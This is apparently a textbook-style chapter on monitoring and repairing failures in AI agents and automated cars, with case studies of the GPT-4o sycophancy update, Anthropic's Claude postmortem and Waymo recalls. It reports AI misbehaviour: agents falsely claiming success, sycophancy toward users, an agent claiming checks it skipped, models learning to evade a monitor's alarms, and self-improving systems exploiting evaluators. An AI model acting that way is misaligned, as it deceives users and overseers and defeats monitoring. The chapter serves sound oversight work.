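Automated monitors can check every conversation within seconds, but they find only what they were built to find. Simple checks sometimes work best. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) examined 30 agent runs, 11 of which failed even though nobody had deliberately introduced a fault. In seven of these, the agent silently stopped before finishing. A five-line program that checked for completion caught all seven with no false alarms. Another program, which checked that every sum of money the agent stated came from a tool's result, raised no false alarms in 25 healthy runs.

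Checks like these are necessary because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks with personal apps, by comparing agents' reports with the apps' databases. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false report of success. Language models that judged the logs often missed these false reports because they took confident wording or a long series of actions as evidence of success. Specialised detectors found four to eight times as many false reports as the best of these models for the same amount of human review.

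User complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to monitor. But users complain only about what they notice and dislike, so they don't report flattery they enjoy. The number of complaints also changes for reasons other than failures, such as a price increase.

When staff override a system, they usually know the right answer, so the override provides both a failure report and a correction. But overrides cover only the decisions that staff see. A falling override rate may mean that the system has improved or that tired staff have stopped checking.

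Outside researchers send few reports, but their reports often include exact steps for reproducing the failure, as CAISI's did for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. These researchers need legal protection, as red teams do, and a published address for reports.

A monitor that raises no alarms is hard to evaluate. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that ran for 12 days on an agent in daily use without raising an alarm. Its developers had decided beforehand not to report precision (the share of alarms that are real) in that case, since it would have meant dividing zero by zero. Users also found no failures that the monitor should have caught. The 12 days therefore showed that the monitor raised no false alarms in that period, but not that it could catch a live failure.

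### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a chatbot fails seriously once in 10,000 conversations. A monitor catches 95% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, there are 100 failures and 999,900 conversations without one:

- Real failures flagged: 100 × 95% = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
- Share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

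More than 99% of the flags are false, even though the monitor classifies 99% of conversations correctly, because failures are so rare. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

A second, slower check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it looks up the customer's records, confirms 95% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 90 real failures and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the cases people review are real, and the review takes about 16 hours. However, the two checks together miss ten failures instead of five.

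The second check needs evidence the first one lacked, since similar models may make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of the cases reaching people would be real.

False alarms also limit what a monitor should do by itself. If this monitor ended every conversation it flagged, it would wrongly cut off 9,999 users. Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with the risk, from extra logging to pausing the task, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. But an exact rule, such as a payment limit, can safely block an action at once.

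Reviewing flagged conversations doesn't reveal the failures that the monitor missed. In this example, there are five among the 989,906 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of including even one. Testers can instead estimate the monitor's catch rate by planting known failures. Where misses are more common, an audit can also identify their causes. The operators of a content-review system described in *PinSieve* (2026) audit the cases it missed and sort them by cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a model that misperceived the content or an ambiguous policy, each of which needs a different repair.

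### Detecting drift

A system can get worse without any dramatic failure. Its inputs may change, for example when customers start sending screenshots instead of scanned receipts. The system may also change, and Bajaj notes that a provider can update a model without telling the companies that use it. Or the right answer may change, as it did when the shop extended its refund period.

Each kind of change needs its own check. Software can detect a change in inputs by comparing this week's messages with those from a reference period, for instance by language, length and topic. The shop can detect a change in the system by running the same few hundred test claims every day. Since these inputs never change, a lasting change in the results suggests that the system has changed. To detect a change in the right answer, people have to grade a sample of recent decisions under the current rules. The daily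 test claims would not have revealed the kettle problem if their expected answers still followed the old policy.

Monitoring accuracy alone can miss drift. Bajaj cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods, while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Small changes are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose clerks review all 2,000 of the agent's daily decisions and normally override 2%, or 40 a day. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 6, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above average goes off at 59 overrides. If the override rate rises to 2.5%, or 50 a day, the alarm takes about nine days on average to go off.

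A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects the same rise in about five days. Each day the shop subtracts 45, which is halfway between the normal and the worrying level, from the number of overrides and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. If the total exceeds 20, the shop investigates. With counts of 52, 47, 55 and 50, the total goes from 7 to 9, 19 and 24, which sets off the alarm on the fourth day. Either method would raise a false alarm about once a year. An alarm shows only that something has changed, and the change could be in the clerks rather than the agent.

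Drift can also make a monitor unreliable. Dubey ran agents at a setting that made their word choice more random, without recalibrating the monitors that looked for unusual behaviour. The monitors caught only one of three invented figures and raised false alarms in 36% of the healthy runs. A team that changes a system therefore has to retest its monitors as well.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

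OpenAI's investigation of its April 2025 update shows how a failure can pass several kinds of test. The company usually checked a new version with automated evaluations, hands-on use by experts, safety tests, and a trial with a small group of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception, but mainly to track progress.

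Only the expert testers had doubts about this update. Some disliked the change in tone, but none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no such test. This fits what Bajaj calls incidental evaluation blindness, in which a failure is detectable but nobody has set up the necessary measurement.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was flattering users. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was only a containment measure, because the fault lay in the model's training.

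The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the cause is less certain than in the kettle example.

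The user trial also measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model trained to win approval would do well on that measure, so the trial was poor evidence that the model lacked this fault.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. After the fuller investigation, the company made several changes to its process:

- Flattery tests became part of the release process.
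- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the user trial went well.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- The company would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

These changes address both the decision and the missing test. A flattery test alone would not help the next time experts sense a fault that no one can yet measure.

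### Three bugs in Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why Claude's answers had become worse for some users. The models themselves had not changed. The faults lay in the software and servers that ran them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
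| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | Change reversed, 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out, at least in Haiku 3.5 | Change reversed, 4–12 September; later an exact method |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted. The first fault initially affected only about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that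 day's change.

The share of requests that were misrouted understates the share of users affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had a much worse experience than others, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same message could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a second bug that the workaround had been masking. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

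Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Because the three faults overlapped and had different effects on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

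On 12 September, the company announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and acted on each. It kept watching for problems and closed the incident five days later. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from faulty set-ups, added a test for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

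Continuous checks on the live service might have caught the routing fault, which tests on correctly configured servers could not detect. But such checks don't guarantee that every fault will be found, since Anthropic's tests missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026.

### Duties to report incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic published these investigations voluntarily. The law requires some failures to be reported, but the duties vary widely. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets out the reporting duties in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The table's other rows give the US Food and Drug Administration's general rules for device makers, the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025.

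| Field | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars, US | A crash within 30 seconds of the automation being in use that involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or a struck pedestrian or cyclist; for self-driving systems, also a tow-away or lesser damage | Five days; the 15th of the next month for lesser damage | The public, with some details removed |
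| Medical devices, US | A death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | 30 days; five working days if urgent action is needed | The public, with some details removed |
| High-risk AI, EU | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authorities |
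| Frontier models, California | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials; the public gets an anonymised annual summary |

None of these duties would clearly have covered the flattering update or the Claude bugs. The rules for cars and medical devices apply to other products, and California's threshold is very high. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, so its reporting rule has had little testing in practice.

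Under the car rule, the reporting deadline starts to run as soon as a company receives an allegation of a crash, even from a news report, whether or not it has checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek approval to collect the reports for another three years.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* allows companies to ask that three fields be kept confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. These are among the fields outsiders most need to diagnose a failure. Without them, a researcher can see that a car hit a cyclist, but may not learn how the crash happened or whether a later version has the same fault.

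### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Public collections of incidents cover many kinds of AI system. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, indexes more than 600 incidents, according to Bajaj. Testers can use these collections to find failure modes they had not considered. For example, a shop planning a chatbot could learn from the Air Canada case to test whether the chatbot invents refund policies.

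The number of incidents can't show how often systems fail, because nobody knows how much use produced them. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. The Californian disengagements that Pan and colleagues analysed show how much exposure matters:

| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
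| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, while Pony AI's rate was nearly three times Waymo's even though it had the fewest disengagements. NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage, so they can't be used to calculate crashes per mile.

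Uneven detection also distorts the counts. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners' complaints. Incidents are also more likely to reach public databases if they are dramatic, involve a famous company or end in court. A rise in reports may therefore reflect better monitoring or more press interest rather than worse systems.

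Pan and colleagues know of no public collection that records agents' failures in service together with how much the agents were used, their software versions and their operating conditions. An operator can start with its own system by logging every task or tool call, including successful ones, so that it can calculate failures per task or call.

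## Repairing the system and checking the repair

A failure record stays open until someone has repaired the system and shown that the repair worked. This was easy for the refused kettle claim, because the fault was in one document that the shop could delete. When the fault is in what a model has learned, developers can usually try several repairs, and each may break something else.

### Choosing a repair

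Suppose the refund agent sometimes accepts receipts that customers have altered. The shop could try any of these repairs (the times are rough):

| Repair | Example | Time | Reach | Usual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | Add altered receipts to the data and train the model again | Weeks to months | Wide; may improve judgement on cases nobody listed | Can change behaviour anywhere |
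| Further training | Fine-tune the existing model on a few hundred corrected examples | Days to weeks | Similar cases, sometimes others | Model loses other skills or distrusts genuine receipts |
| Changed instructions | Tell the agent to compare each receipt with the order record | Minutes to write, hours to test | Every conversation, if the model complies | Shifts unrelated answers |
| Filter | A separate program rejects images that show signs of editing | Hours to days | Only what the filter recognises | Blocks some genuine receipts |
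| Narrower permissions | Lower the payment limit from $200 to $50 | Minutes to hours | Every payment, whatever the cause of the error | More work for clerks |
| Changed interface | Ask for an order number instead of a photograph | Days to weeks | Everyone who uses the page | Some customers give up |
| Smaller operating envelope | Send all photographed receipts to clerks | Minutes to hours | Every case in the excluded condition | No automated service there |

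Narrower permissions and a smaller envelope are good first repairs because they work even if the engineers have misdiagnosed the fault, but they don't improve the agent's judgement. Suppose 5% of the shop's 2,000 daily claims come with photographed receipts, and the agent gets 8% of those wrong. Clerks get 1% of claims wrong, so sending them all the claims with photographed receipts would cut the errors from eight a day to about one, but would give the clerks 100 extra claims a day to handle.

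In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it was still developing the final repair, according to NHTSA. A temporary restriction like this needs someone responsible for it and a review date, or the final repair may never be finished.

Training has the widest reach and the least predictable side effects, because it can change how a model handles cases that nobody has seen. Even a small change to a model's instructions can have side effects. A single line that Anthropic added to shorten Claude Code's answers also lowered their quality. Badagi and colleagues at the software consultancy Thoughtworks recommend storing every version of a prompt and retesting it, as developers do with program code.

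The shop should make one change at a time where it can, as in a staged release, so that it knows which repair reduced the failures. The maker of an authorised medical device must also check whether its approved change plan covers the repair.

### Turning failures into training examples and regression tests

A recorded failure contains most of a training example: the input, the documents and tools available, and the wrong output. Someone still has to supply the right output. The shop might proceed as follows:

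1. Confirm the failure and write the correct decision, with the reason for it.
2. Remove the customer's personal details.
3. Put all the records from one customer or supplier into one group, so that near copies stay together.
4. Assign some groups at random to training and the rest to testing.
5. Write variations of the training cases, with other products, amounts and wording.
6. Add similar cases in which the old decision was right, such as a receipt that is creased but genuine.

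Without the last step, the model could learn to reject every untidy receipt. It would then handle all the recorded failures correctly but wrongly refuse many honest customers.

The cases set aside for testing become regression tests, which the shop repeats after each change to check that the fault has not returned. A case used for training cannot also test whether the repair extends to new cases, because the model may have learned the answer. Suppose the shop has 60 recorded failures and trains on 40 of them. Afterwards the agent gets all 40 right, but only 11 of the other 20. The result on the 20 is the better guide to next month's claims. Even if the agent got all 20 right, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for claims of that kind is below about 14%, so it needs more test cases than it may expect.

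Training cases can stay in the regression suite under a separate label. If the agent starts failing one of them again, something has gone wrong, but passing them is only weak evidence that it will handle new claims correctly.

The rule applies to instructions too. An engineer who edits a prompt until it passes 20 test cases has fitted the prompt to those cases, even without training the model. Engineers can use one set of cases while editing and keep a second set unseen until they have finished. If they study a case from the second set earlier, they can replace it with a new one.

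Regression tests for ordinary software usually give the same result every time. An agent that handles a particular claim correctly 90% of the time has a 26% chance of failing it at least twice in ten runs, even if nobody has changed anything. If the shop treated two or more failures as a sign of damage, a suite of 100 such claims would raise about 26 false alarms. The shop would do better to compare the totals for whole groups of claims and then look closely at the groups that got worse.

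Badagi and colleagues advise running the suite continuously as well as after each known change, in case a provider updates the model unannounced.

### When a repair does more harm than good

Testing only the failures can make a harmful repair look like a success. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of claims, and a repair fixes 80% of those. It also breaks 1.5% of the claims that the agent used to handle correctly. Out of 10,000 claims:

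| | Claims | Failures before the repair | Failures after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that used to fail | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Claims that used to succeed | 9,900 | 0 | 148.5 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 168.5 (about 1.69%) |

The repair raised the total failure rate by more than two-thirds. Good claims are 99 times as common as bad ones, so even a slight increase in failures on good claims can outweigh a large improvement on bad ones. This repair reduces the total only if it causes failures on fewer than about 0.81% of the good claims (80 ÷ 9,900).

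A small regression suite could miss the problem. If the repair breaks 1.5% of good claims, a sample of 100 good claims has a 22% chance of containing none of the broken ones. The shop would need to test about 370 good claims and find no new failures before it could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the damage was below the break-even point.

The shop should also rerun the old version on the same cases. The agent refused the kettle claim in 13 of 20 runs, so a repair that did nothing would still appear to fix about a third of such claims if the shop tried each one once. Some claims that the agent handled correctly the first time will also fail on a second run by chance, and an engineer could wrongly blame the repair. The shop can measure the repair's effect by running both versions several times and comparing their failure rates.

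The severity of the failures can change whether a repair is worth keeping. If the 80 repaired failures were large payments to fraudsters, and the new ones are claims that the agent needlessly refers to a clerk, the shop may well keep the repair. If the two kinds of failure are equally serious, the shop could use the repaired version only for the claims that need it, such as those with photographed receipts, and the old version for the rest.

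### Repairs that remove only the sign of a fault

Suppose the agent skips its check of the order record on 5% of claims but tells customers it has checked. The shop finds these cases by comparing the agent's messages with its log of tool calls, then trains the agent on examples that omit the false statement. The agent still skips the check on 5% of claims, but the mismatches disappear, so the shop loses the evidence it was using to find the fault.

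Filters can also hide a failure without correcting it. A program that deletes abusive words from a chatbot's answers makes the transcripts look better, but the model may still insult people in other words. Raising an alarm's threshold reduces the number of alarms but not the number of failures. A workaround can hide a second fault. For example, Anthropic exposed a compiler bug when it removed a workaround from its servers.

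Such measures are reasonable for containment, since a filter that stops most harmful answers protects users while engineers look for the cause. But it is a mistake to close the record once the filter is in place.

Testers can check whether a repair fixed the cause by measuring the failure in a way that the repair did not use. In the example, they would count skipped checks in the tool log, regardless of what the agent tells customers. They can also turn off the filter in a test environment to see what the model produces without it, and try the same request in very different words.

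A model trained against a monitor's alarms may learn to avoid setting them off without giving up the behaviour they are meant to detect, which would make the monitor less useful for finding later failures. Developers should therefore keep at least one monitor, or a regular human review, out of training.

Repairs are harder to check in systems that change themselves. Pan and colleagues point out that a self-improving system's higher score may come from exploiting its evaluator, and that an update may damage earlier abilities. They recommend that every update the system keeps be treated as a repair, with a record of the exact version before and after, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates. A person should confirm any change with serious consequences.

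### Whether a repair carries over to new failures

Engineers overfit to known failures when they repair the recorded cases and little else. To measure this, testers need several groups of cases that differ in how closely they resemble the ones behind the repair. An experiment with the altered receipts might give these invented results:

| Cases | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Reduction |
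|---|---|---|---|
| Altered receipts used in training | 60% | 2% | 97% |
| New altered receipts | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Forged delivery notes, a related fraud | 40% | 36% | 10% |
| Ordinary claims | 1% | 1.2% | None; failures rose by a fifth |

A developer who published only the first row would greatly exaggerate the repair's success. The second row shows that the repair works well on new examples of the same failure, and the third shows that it barely helps with a related failure. The experiment also needs a control, such as a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on ordinary claims. If that copy improves just as much, training on the recorded failures had no added benefit.

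Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025) that tracked an image classifier through such retraining. The researchers altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using two known methods of attack at several strengths. They counted the classifier's errors as training went on. Accuracy sometimes fell and later recovered, so a developer who tested at the wrong moment could have misjudged the repair. The experiment counted failures only for those two attacks within that range of strengths, so it doesn't establish whether training on one kind of failure protects a system against another.

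Developers should assume that a repair made against recorded deliberate attacks gives only limited protection against new ones. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers adapt to a defence, and this applies to any repair that stops only the recorded attacks.

### Measuring reliability growth

A single repair can succeed while the system as a whole gets no better, for instance because each new release introduces as many faults as the team removes. Reliability growth means that the failure rate per unit of exposure falls as the team finds and repairs faults. Engineers often measure it with the Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he worked:

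N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer over time if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

Suppose a team tests an agent for 1,000 hours, repairing it as they go, and sees failures at 10, 40, 110, 230, 480 and 800 hours. The gaps are clearly growing. To estimate β, the team divides the total test time by each failure time, takes the natural logarithms and adds them up:

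ln(1,000/10) + ln(1,000/40) + … + ln(1,000/800) = 4.61 + 3.22 + 2.21 + 1.47 + 0.73 + 0.22 = 12.46

The estimate of β is the number of failures divided by this sum, which is 6 ÷ 12.46, or about 0.48. The failure rate at the end of the test is β times the average rate, or 0.48 × 6 ÷ 1,000. That is one failure per 346 hours, compared with an average of one per 167 hours over the whole test. The average combines several versions, most of which no longer exist, so the rate at the end of the test better predicts how often the version that the team would release will fail.

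Six failures are little evidence, though. A 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.18 to 0.94, so the data only just rule out a constant failure rate. If the team kept testing and repairing with the same success, the model would predict two or three more failures in the next 1,000 hours and a rate of about one per 500 hours by the end of that period. If the repairs stopped, the rate should stay near one per 346 hours, because testing alone does not improve the system.

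The model also assumes that the tests stay equally hard. A team that moved from difficult claims to easy ones after 200 hours could get the same β without repairing anything. For an agent that is sometimes idle, tasks or tool calls usually measure exposure better than hours do.

### Reliability growth in California's road tests

Pan and colleagues looked for growth in the Californian disengagements of December 2017 to November 2019. They used a simpler model than Crow-AMSAA, in which each company's disengagements per mile change by a constant percentage every month. Their estimates and standard errors imply these changes:

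| Company | Monthly change in disengagements per mile | 95% confidence interval | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −7% | −9% to −5% | Yes |
| Pony AI | −14% | −20% to −6% | Yes |
| Waymo | −2% | −5% to +1% | No |
| Zoox | +1% | −4% to +5% | No |

At these rates, disengagements per mile would fall by about 58% in a year at Cruise and 83% at Pony AI. Pan and colleagues conclude that the sensible course for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Waymo nevertheless had the lowest disengagement rate of the four over the two years, and a company with few failures left may find the remaining ones harder to remove. Zoox drove the fewest miles, so its result is the least informative.

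The model can't show what caused the improvements either. Monthly totals hide differences between cars, and Pan and colleagues say changes in fleets and routes may explain the uneven counts. A company that moved its tests from city streets to quiet suburbs would probably report fewer disengagements with the same software.

Even a real fall in disengagements is weak evidence of safety. The count misses hazards that nobody reacts to, and it depends on when safety drivers decide to take over. A company could lower it by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous. A cautious driver who takes over before every awkward junction raises the count even though nothing has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues also warn against pooling disengagements with rarer, more severe crashes without a model of severity.

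### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the US regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on before the lights had stopped flashing or the bus had folded away its stop arm.

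This was a regression, since the older feature had not caused the behaviour before. It was also rare enough for ordinary test driving to miss. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars then covered about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of ordinary driving would have had about a 43% chance of producing none. Tests that concentrated on stopped school buses would have been far more likely to reveal the fault.

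Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, within about a week of the release reaching most of the fleet. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and NHTSA opened an investigation. On 30 October a company committee decided to install a repair outside the normal release schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which makes the effect of the main repair harder to isolate.

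Reports of violations continued. In a letter dated 20 November, the public school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five had happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the repair, because the installation took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for several hours each morning and afternoon. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a suitable repair (Topka, 2025).

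Waymo refused to suspend the service and said it believed the recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software, so the recall required no further work.

By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the new cases had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, states that on 12 January the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, "is this a school bus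 with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

The November repair changed how a car weighed staying stopped against getting out of the way, so it could not have prevented a person from mistakenly giving the car false information. A regression test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, but one that included remote assistants might have caught it. Waymo could also have considered other repairs, such as requiring a second opinion before a car passes a suspected school bus.

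In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The repair did not end the violations, but it may have reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%.

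Outsiders can't make that comparison with the real figures because NHTSA's filing treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. The blog also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If every violation led to a citation, about 20 school weeks without one would suggest a rate below one violation every seven weeks. But Waymo's recall report listed only 12 citations for a period in which Austin alone recorded more than 12 violations, so many violations may not lead to citations. The query remains open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the repair was inadequate.

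### Repeated repairs for closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its cars much sooner when they began to enter closed freeway lanes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

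This time Waymo also changed the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company began installing it on 16 June, and its cars began returning to freeways nine days later.

The cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In another case, a car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a moving roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, but there is no final repair yet.

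Keeping the cars off freeways prevents these failures even if faults remain. Before lifting the restriction, Waymo will need to test closures that differ from the recorded ones. The cars missed ramp signs in April, drove between cones in May and tried to pass a police roadblock in November, so a new version could handle all three and still fail at another kind of closure.
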